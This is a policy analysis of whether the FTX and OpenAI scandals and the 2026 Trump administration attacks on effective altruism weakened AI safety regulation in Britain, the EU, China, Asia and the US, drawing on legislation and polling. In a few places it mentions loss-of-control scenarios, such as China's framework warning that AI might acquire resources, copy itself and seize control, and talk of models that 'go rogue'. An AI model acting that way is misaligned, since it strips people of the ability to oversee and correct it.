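Most explanations for the delay concern trade and growth rather than Sam Bankman-Fried. Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian in early 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Queen Mary University's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* links the change of direction to Britain's wish to avoid American tariffs. In a June 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords said that Britain "fears impeding growth" and pointed to Europe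 as a warning.

The testing institute did much better than the bill, although its growth was not guaranteed. DSIT planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. The institute will get only part of the £500 million that the November 2026 Budget added for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

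The institute also kept the companies' trust. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Cavanaugh was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funds, so the praise is not entirely disinterested, but the decision to give the institute access was Anthropic's.

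People from EA-funded organisations continued to advise the government. Jade Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI before working at OpenAI. She later became the testing institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the website of the former AI Safety Institute. A government avoiding a law because of EA's reputation would probably have avoided these appointments first, since they were easier to change and the press had already complained about similar ones.

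Groups without EA's reputation didn't get a law either. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, called for a regulator that could demand access to models and set conditions for their release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the testing institute had world-class expertise but no connection to enforcement.

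A committee of MPs reached much the same conclusion in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Because companies cooperate voluntarily, the government can't count on seeing a model before its release, hearing about an incident, or getting a company to act when the two disagree about a danger.

### Britain's change of tone in late 2026

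Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, talked more openly than his Labour predecessor about losing control of AI. On 30 November he told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He set up a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs, and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

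This is close to what AI safety advocates had been saying for years, but the reasons for the change were recent. A cyberattack that probably used AI tools had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The testing institute had also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

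He still did not promise a law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government had refused in September to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, though it was considering narrower measures on national security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law, because a developer who copies material without permission risks being sued but isn't forbidden to train a model.

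About a week later the minister sounded more willing, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). But on 1 December Khan (2026) was still complaining in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Labour would not commit to new laws.

So the British government accepted loss of control, the idea most closely associated with effective altruists, but was unwilling to accept the downsides of acting on it. Stigma around effective altruism would more likely have led ministers to pass a cybersecurity law without ever mentioning loss of control.

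### How frontier models got into the EU's AI Act

In 2021, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. As late as July 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham, 2023) reported an MEP's view that the law was about AI's role in everyday life.

By then governments and the European Parliament had proposed to cover general-purpose models as well. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for this, and most of the people Politico interviewed agreed that its lobbying had been effective. NEWS.am notes that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to the institute.

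Talks on the final text broke down on 10 November 2023 because France and Germany opposed binding rules for the models, according to Time. The breakdown came a week before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, so the firing can't have caused it. Social Europe blamed lobbying. In October, French, German and Italian officials had met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation, and the German economy minister afterwards called for "innovation-friendly" rules.

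If anything, the OpenAI crisis helped the supporters of regulation. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said it showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Fortune, 2023). CEPA, a think tank, thought the crisis might defeat the French, German and Italian campaign for self-regulation, because negotiators could say that even OpenAI's board shared their fears.

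Negotiators agreed on binding rules on 8 December, three weeks after the firing. Benifei had already wanted them, so his remark doesn't show that the crisis changed anyone's vote. It does show that a politician could conclude from the crisis that the company was too important to be left to its own directors, even though the popular view in Silicon Valley, which Brian Armstrong shared, was that activists were destroying it.

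FTX's collapse doesn't seem to have isolated AI safety groups in Brussels either. During the final talks, the campaigning organisation Avaaz published an open letter against relying on voluntary codes. The Future of Life Institute signed it alongside a public service union federation, a civil liberties network and Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying and could easily have objected to signing with the institute.

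The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Fortune (2025). This is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order, and low enough to cover GPT-4. Developers have to test such a model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

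### The Code of Practice and the people behind it

The Act left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires companies that sign it to assess four dangers in their most powerful models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The US government had just dropped loss of control from its own institute's instructions.

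Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another. The Centre, an EA-funded organisation, therefore had a formal role in writing European guidance on catastrophic risk two years after FTX failed.

The AI ethics camp had more to complain about than the AI safety camp. In March 2025, Benifei and other legislators protested that a draft of the code had made it optional to assess several risks to democracy and fundamental rights. If AI safety's damaged reputation had shaped the draft, the people worried about catastrophe should have fared worse than those worried about discrimination.

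The US government also criticized the draft. It found "flaws" and repeated many of the American technology companies' objections, according to Politico (2025). The code came out two months late but still covered loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, also recruited from AI safety circles. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the first member of the office's safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and that another member came from Britain's testing institute. The office had trouble filling its top posts, but Transformer points to low pay by industry standards rather than reputation.

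In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that many officials in the unit have EA links and that their concern with catastrophe is gaining influence. Such articles could eventually cause a backlash, as Politico's Horizon investigation might have done in Washington. For now, they are evidence that EA-linked people gained influence in Brussels after the scandals.

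### Pressure to delay the European rules

Europe shared the worries about growth that weakened AI safety elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the EU as turning partly from regulation towards innovation because critics feared that strict rules would drive away investment and talent. Kraus notes that Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act.

The Commission refused to change its timetable in July 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). By the end of the year it was proposing delays itself. Talks on the delays broke down in spring 2026, mainly over machinery and medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*). Negotiators agreed in May to extend some deadlines and give the AI Office more central control over general-purpose AI (Foxxe Labs, *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*).

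This left the rules for frontier models almost unchanged. The AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine the developers of these models on 2 August 2026, as planned, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A month or two earlier, the Commission had appointed 60 independent experts to advise on frontier models, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

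It is too early to know how strict the office will be. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, says that the office's use of its new powers is difficult to predict. So far the office has mostly relied on "technical compliance dialogues", which could mean either careful supervision or friendly conversation.

### China

China developed its own AI safety policy with little help from effective altruists. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These checks are mostly about political content and social order, so they are only distantly related to what Western AI safety groups want.

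Official texts began to cover catastrophic risk too. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might someday acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version published a year later gave loss of control more prominence. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance.

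Chinese officials have warned about loss of control without much public alarm over AI. In polling that David Sacks cited to Fortune, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. Sacks took the gap as proof that EA money had frightened Americans. But the Chinese warnings suggest that a government can take loss of control seriously without EA-funded lobbyists or a frightened public.

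Western AI safety researchers may have had some influence. In March 2024, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a joint statement in Beijing on "red lines" for AI, after a meeting that a Western AI safety nonprofit helped organise. It is hard to tell how much such meetings affected the standards committee.

Advocates had little influence to lose in China before FTX collapsed, so China is a poor test of what a scandal does to them. It is better evidence that concern about catastrophic AI risk could spread without EA being popular, or even known.

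### Japan, South Korea and the scientific report

Japan and South Korea are better tests of what happens without EA stigma, because both are democracies where companies and campaigners can lobby. Their governments were also cautious about regulation. Kraus reports that Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use, and that commentators called South Korea's law much friendlier to innovation than the EU's. South Korea's law did require developers of very large models to assess and reduce their risks, so it was less of a defeat for AI safety than Japan's.

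Australia set up a new AI safety institute after Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. In May 2026 it agreed to share research with the British institute. But Australia is the home of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped inspire effective altruism, so it can't count as a country where nobody has heard of the movement.

Interest in AI safety also extended far beyond EA's home countries. More than 100 experts have worked on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads and Britain supports, and over 30 governments nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. But the report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies, so a government could take part without agreeing to regulate anything.

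### Law and trade explain more than reputation

| Place | How well known EA was | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Well known in AI policy | Reporting rule repealed, testing continuing |
| Britain | Well known in AI policy | Larger testing institute, no frontier AI law |
| European Union | Known mainly to specialists | Binding rules, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Japan and South Korea | Little known | Lighter laws |
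| China | Hardly known | Compulsory checks on public services, official warnings about loss of control |

The British government gave its testers more money and better access while the US government was narrowing its institute's mandate, and Japan chose a law that placed few requirements on companies. If reputation had been decisive, AI safety would have had similar results in Britain and the United States, and better ones in Japan than in either.

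AI safety got more in Brussels than in Washington, and EA was less notorious there. This comparison seems to give the strongest support to the claim that reputation mattered, but the two places also differ in how hard it is to undo a rule. Trump could cancel Biden's order with one signature. Changing the AI Act requires agreement between the Parliament and the member states, and the 2026 talks showed how hard that is even for a modest delay. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy usually survives, so we would expect the European rules to last and a British bill that nobody had introduced to remain unintroduced.

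The EU's legal tradition probably mattered as well. The EU had regulated products and personal data for decades, and it had started on the AI Act 19 months before FTX collapsed. AI safety advocates only had to get frontier models added to a law that was coming anyway, which is much easier than persuading a British minister to start one.

A lack of large AI companies is a less convincing explanation. It may have made European politicians more willing to regulate American firms, and France did turn against the rules after Mistral appeared. But Britain also has few companies that build frontier models, apart from Google DeepMind, and it hasn't legislated, while China has several and regulates them.

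These places also influenced one another, so they are not independent tests. Fear of Trump's tariffs seems to have helped delay the British bill. If EA stigma contributed to the change in Washington, it could therefore have helped delay the bill even if no British minister cared about it. That would require stigma to have mattered a good deal in Washington, and the evidence from 2025 gives little reason to think it did.

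## Did the public turn against regulating AI?

The public did not turn against regulating AI. American polls show that worry about AI dipped in 2024 and then grew, and by late 2026 large majorities wanted safety standards for AI companies. Neither scandal had a clear effect on the polls. But hardly any voters called AI their most important issue, so politicians could usually ignore the majority with little political risk.

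### Opinion after FTX collapsed

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked US adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. CAIS had taken money from FTX, which collapsed months before the survey.

Rethink then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Distrust of the people behind the statement was not a recurring theme. Since people could write whatever they liked, this is fairly good evidence that few of them consciously rejected the statement because of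 FTX or effective altruism (EA), which most Americans had never heard of.

It is much harder to tell whether agreement would have been higher without FTX, because nobody seems to have asked a comparable question before November 2022. Our World in Data notes that long-run opinion data on AI is rare. In one of the few exceptions, YouGov has asked workers since January 2021 whether they fear that machines will take over their jobs, but the answers are a poor guide to their views on catastrophic risk.

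### The same question from 2023 to 2025

The effect of the OpenAI crisis is easier to test. YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 how worried they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has repeated the question several times since.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 43% |
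| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |

In 2023, YouGov tested whether the wording pushed people towards worry. It let them answer that AI could not end humanity, and stopped asking about the proposed pause in AI development first. The result was again 46%. But AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction that worried people.

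YouGov happened to ask the question on 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The result was three points lower than in April, a difference that could be due to chance. The poll was also too early to show the full effect of the crisis, because OpenAI had not yet agreed to take Altman back.

The drop to 36% a year later, which MarketingProfs reports, is too large to dismiss as chance. It came after the OpenAI crisis, so it is the best sign of possible damage in these polls. But the 36% figure covers everyone polled, including people who had never followed the story. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were worried. This group was presumably more likely to have heard that effective altruists had tried to remove Altman, so we would expect it to be less worried than average if the story had made people dismiss AI risk. Without earlier YouGov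 figures for the same group, we can't tell whether its opinion had changed, so this is only a rough version of the audience test.

The recovery also fits badly with lasting reputational damage. YouGov (2025) found that worry rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, although nothing happened in those three months to restore EA's reputation. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. A simpler explanation is that the warnings of 2023 faded from the news, and people then became more worried as they saw more of AI.

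Worrying about extinction is also different from wanting regulation. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about regulation in spring 2026, 48% wanted AI to be "much more regulated", up from 41% when YouGov had asked the same question earlier.

### How worried people were in 2026

Other pollsters who repeated their questions also found growing hostility to AI. Gallup (2026) has asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Pew Research Center (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about jobs, and Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) tracked opinion on AI data centers.

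| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good (ages 18 to 29) | 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 | 47% in 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| Emerson College Polling | Opposed to data centres | 42% in December 2025 | 63% in July 2026 |

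Most of these questions have little to do with catastrophic risk. Someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity prices without thinking about losing control of AI. But the trends do rule out a general shift in favour of AI that might have reduced support for safety rules.

In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it "almost certain to happen". The headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is too strong, because people can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it.

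Small changes in wording make a large difference to poll results, so it would also be wrong to conclude from YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Politico's 63% that worry had risen by 17 points. The Argument, a magazine that surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, found that only about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause extinction. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could call the risk moderate, feel concerned about it and still say extinction is unlikely.

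The answers on policy were more consistent. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but that is easy to agree with because the question included no trade-off. The polling that Hashim and colleagues cite is more convincing because it did include one, and 60% still wanted to slow AI down to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. The public was therefore closer to AI safety groups than to the White House, though it did not support the complete halt that some groups want.

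### A growing gap between left and right

Opinion did become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. That month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

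Conservatives were no less worried about AI than they had been in 2023, but their worry had not grown as fast as liberals' had. The most obvious possible reason is loyalty to a president who opposed regulation. Distrust of EA could also have contributed, but only among voters who knew what EA was and connected it to AI.

### How 0.5% and 56% can both be right

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue, as distinct from which side they take. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) discusses two polls from autumn 2026 that seem to contradict each other on the salience of AI. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, under 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In NBC's November exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

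The pollsters asked different questions. Times/Siena respondents could give only one answer, so choosing AI meant putting it ahead of the cost of living, immigration and every other issue. The exit pollsters asked about AI and data centres by name, and voters could call them a major factor without ranking them above anything else.

Among 1,000 voters who answered both questions in line with these results, 560 would call AI a crucial or major factor when asked about it by name, but fewer than five would name it as the single most important issue. The two results are consistent, because at least 555 of the 560 would care more about something else. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the exit poll were most concerned about the economy.

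| Poll in 2026 | What people could choose | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena, October | One most important issue | Under 0.5% |
| Puck, July | First choice from a list of 16 issues | 2% |
| NBC, October | One most important issue | 3% |
| Puck, July | First or second choice from the same list | 4% |
| The Argument, May and June | Top two issues | 6% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Crucial or major factor, alongside any others | 56% |

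AI's share in Puck (2026) doubled when the same people could pick a second issue, which shows how much the number of choices matters. Even then, AI was far behind the cost of living (45%) and political corruption (30%).

Both kinds of question can mislead. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' main worry about data centres was the price of electricity. Some people who named the cost of living may therefore have been thinking partly about AI, which a question that allows only one answer would miss. But the exit poll combined AI with data centres, so its 56% includes people who cared only about their electricity bills. Neither figure measures how many Americans vote on the risk of losing control of AI, and that number is probably very small.

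Reason also notes that even NBC's 3% was a big change from 2024, when practically nobody would have called data centres the country's top issue. The issue was becoming more important to the public, although it still mattered much less than AI safety groups would have liked.

### Polls by people with an interest in the result

Some of this polling comes from organisations that wanted a particular answer. In November 2026 Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The poll may have been sound, but a campaign group can choose which questions to ask and which results to publish, and one that wants Democrats to oppose data centres would have had little reason to publicise a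 disappointing result.

AI companies could also word poll questions to favor their side. A company that wants Congress to override state laws could ask whether voters prefer one national rule to 50 different ones, and would probably get a majority. The best protection against this is a question that a neutral pollster has repeated without changing the wording, so the YouGov series is more useful here than a dramatic figure from a single poll.

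### Which messages and labels people like

People can support regulation without liking the arguments AI safety groups make for it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared such arguments by testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

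Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might give everything a high score. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so the averages should be fairly precise.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

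The method measures only relative appeal, so existential risk could have come last even if people found all six themes persuasive. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and one odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Two of the researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, which already favoured talking about nearer harms. Still, the result agrees with what people told Rethink in 2023, when many who rejected the extinction statement said other problems were more urgent.

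Rethink Priorities tested labels as well as messages. In one study of about 1,400 US adults, some people read about a movement to make advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while others read about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. Across the causes tested, people generally preferred the milder description, with the largest differences for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds.

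A second study divided about 2,100 Americans into three groups, which saw either names such as "effective altruism", descriptions of what the names meant, or both. People rated effective altruism lower when they saw only the name than when they saw a description, with or without the name, mainly because more of them gave a neutral answer. If the name had been toxic, many people would probably have reacted badly to it on its own, but most seem not to have known what it meant.

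In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated several ideas after Britain's 2024 election, given both names and descriptions. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk were the most popular. EA was slightly less popular, about level with action on climate change. Longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, was much less popular than any of them. Forecasters on a prediction market had wrongly expected EA to be more popular than catastrophic risk reduction.

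These were pilot studies that could detect only fairly large differences, and Rethink is close to the movement it was studying. But they suggest that by 2024 the British public liked AI safety at least as much as EA. An advocate would therefore gain little by mentioning EA to ordinary voters, and probably wouldn't be hurt much if those voters learned of the connection.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

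None of these studies tested whether people like an AI proposal less when they learn that effective altruists support it. Ratings of EA as an idea don't measure this, because a person could think EA sounds pleasant and still distrust a law that its donors had paid to promote.

The experiment would be cheap. If only a random half of the sample hears that effective altruists back the law, the number of people needed in each half is roughly:

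n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who would support the law without the label, and d is the smallest drop the pollster wants to detect. With 60% support and a drop of five points, n is 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,500 people in each group. This would give the pollster about an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The two groups would total about 3,000 people, about as many as The Argument surveyed.

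Since few people know that Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, a third group should also hear about FTX. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much harm the scandal does once people know about it. Without such an experiment, any claim about whether EA's name puts voters off AI safety laws is a guess.

### Popular with voters, weak in Washington

AI safety could have lost influence even though public support held steady. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests mostly decide the outcome. They are campaigners who want to mobilise the public, but their argument fits what happened in 2025, when the government dropped its reporting rule and narrowed the testing institute's mandate while Americans were becoming more worried about AI.

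Suppose a member of Congress represents 300,000 voters, of whom 60% want AI regulated and only 0.5% would change their vote over it. If the member opposed regulation, they would disagree with 180,000 voters but risk losing at most 1,500 votes. Unless the race is very close, a large donor or a trusted adviser could easily matter more. If the member stopped trusting AI safety groups because of the OpenAI crisis, the groups could lose a vote in Congress without any change in public opinion. The polls therefore make it unlikely that the scandals hurt AI safety through voters, but they are very little evidence of whether lawmakers trusted its advocates less.

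Congressional staff did not think voters were demanding action on AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6% of senior staff, including 7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans, expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms. By September, some politicians had changed their tone. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in a tight race, said "we must slow down development of AI".

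Public opinion that seems harmless to politicians can quickly start to hurt them. The Argument's political data director compared AI with abortion in a discussion of the outlet's poll. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was always unpopular, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, another participant, worried that voters would not care as much about AI without a crisis.

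## Did the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism weaken AI safety?

The attacks had not visibly weakened AI safety by early December 2026, although it could still lose Republican votes because of them. In mid-September, senior officials denounced effective altruism (EA) by name. A month later, a White House task force commissioned a report that would cover the control of AI models, and in November voters elected a Congress much more eager to regulate AI. Most of this had other causes, so it doesn't prove the attacks had no effect. But it is hard to name a bill, an appointment or a candidate that AI safety lost because of them.

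### What the officials said

The officials were reacting to AI company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for slower development because of the risk of catastrophe. Trump rejected the idea immediately. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). On social media, Trump compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" (the allegations about his 2016 campaign and Russia) and to his impeachments.

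Other officials attacked the people behind the warnings. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, called EA-linked groups part of the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that the rules they wanted would handicap American companies. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

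None of the remarks that Scribner and Forlini quote mentions FTX or the OpenAI board. The board crisis would have been an awkward example, because directors with EA ties had fired Altman less than three years earlier, and officials were now blaming EA for a slowdown that he supported. The EA label also covered Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, although according to Scribner neither has identified as an effective altruist.

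FTX may still have helped the officials indirectly. Scribner's article, written for people who had never heard of EA, mentions Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction, so readers who looked up EA after the Pentagon's attacks would soon have learned about it. But officials had other material that suited a Republican audience better. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and notes that some have argued for open borders, a point hostile social media accounts were already publicising.

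The attacks were also partly a result of AI safety's influence, so they are poor evidence that it was losing. For years, officials could ignore EA because only its own members and a few researchers were asking for a slowdown. Once the heads of the leading companies asked for one, the White House had to answer them.

### What the White House did

The administration had started to examine powerful models more closely before the attacks. Trump had ordered classified tests of their hacking abilities and, in June 2026, had called for voluntary early government access to new models.

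The attacks did not reverse this. In early October the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force first met the following week. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and told Michael to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

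AI safety groups had wanted both. Howard Lutnick left loss of control out of the American testing centre's instructions in June 2025, and 16 months later a more senior body put the control of models on its agenda. Incident reporting is central to the California and New York laws. Michael called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, and a month later he was in charge of carrying out one of its most practical proposals.

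However, these were gains in agenda-setting, not binding rules. A task force can write a report that nobody acts on, and an official who dislikes a policy can carry it out badly.

AI safety advocates did lose the argument over an international slowdown, which Trump rejected in the same week his officials attacked EA. But he had opposed this kind of restriction since his 2023 campaign, so the attacks probably helped justify a decision he would have made anyway.

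### What Congress did

About three weeks after the Pentagon's post, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". He also partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act, the bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. His support suggests that the attacks hadn't made AI safety too embarrassing for Republicans, since they should otherwise have started to avoid it that autumn.

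Hashim and Irwin list several other proposals from the same few weeks, nearly all from Democrats:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned House bill | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs | Create a federal agency to set standards, and an "emergency switch" to shut models down |
| Senate framework | Maria Cantwell | Put frontier models under "constant oversight" by the government and independent experts |
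| Liability bill | Lori Trahan | Focus on legal liability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence |

Proposing a bill is easy, and Hashim and Irwin expected none of these to pass in 2026. But the dispute over them was about who should regulate AI companies, and neither side's objections had anything to do with effective altruism. Many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws, and their leaders resented Trahan for proposing it without them. On the other side, Adam Thierer, who had recommended preempting state laws the year before, said there could be no deal unless Cantwell accepted preemption.

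### Alex Bores's defeat

The 2026 elections tested AI safety's political influence in a different way, because two of its best-known legislators, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, ran for Congress. Wiener wrote California's AI safety bills, and Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In October 2025, Hashim wrote in *The AI midterms have already begun* that their campaigns would show whether technology companies' money would crush a candidate who ran on AI safety.

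Opponents could easily link both men to EA. When they announced their campaigns, supporters wrote long appeals for donations on LessWrong, a forum popular with effective altruists, and many commenters said they were giving each candidate the $7,000 maximum. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day. Hashim noted that money had not been enough to elect Carrick Flynn, a candidate with EA backing, in 2022, when FTX was still solvent.

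Bores finished second in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, even though Public First, the network backed by Anthropic, had spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, had spent more than $8.1 million against him. Both figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Earlier in the campaign, Irwin predicted in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* that other Democrats would become more afraid of regulating AI if Bores lost. The bills of that autumn suggest that they didn't. One reason is that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Because voters chose between two supporters of regulation, Bores's defeat is very weak evidence of what they thought about AI safety, and even weaker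 evidence of what they thought about EA.

Lasher's victory speech suggests that money from AI companies had become a liability, whichever side it supported. Fortune (2026) reports that he promised both companies involved, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He did not distinguish between the company whose president had funded the attacks on Bores and the company that had paid to defend Bores.

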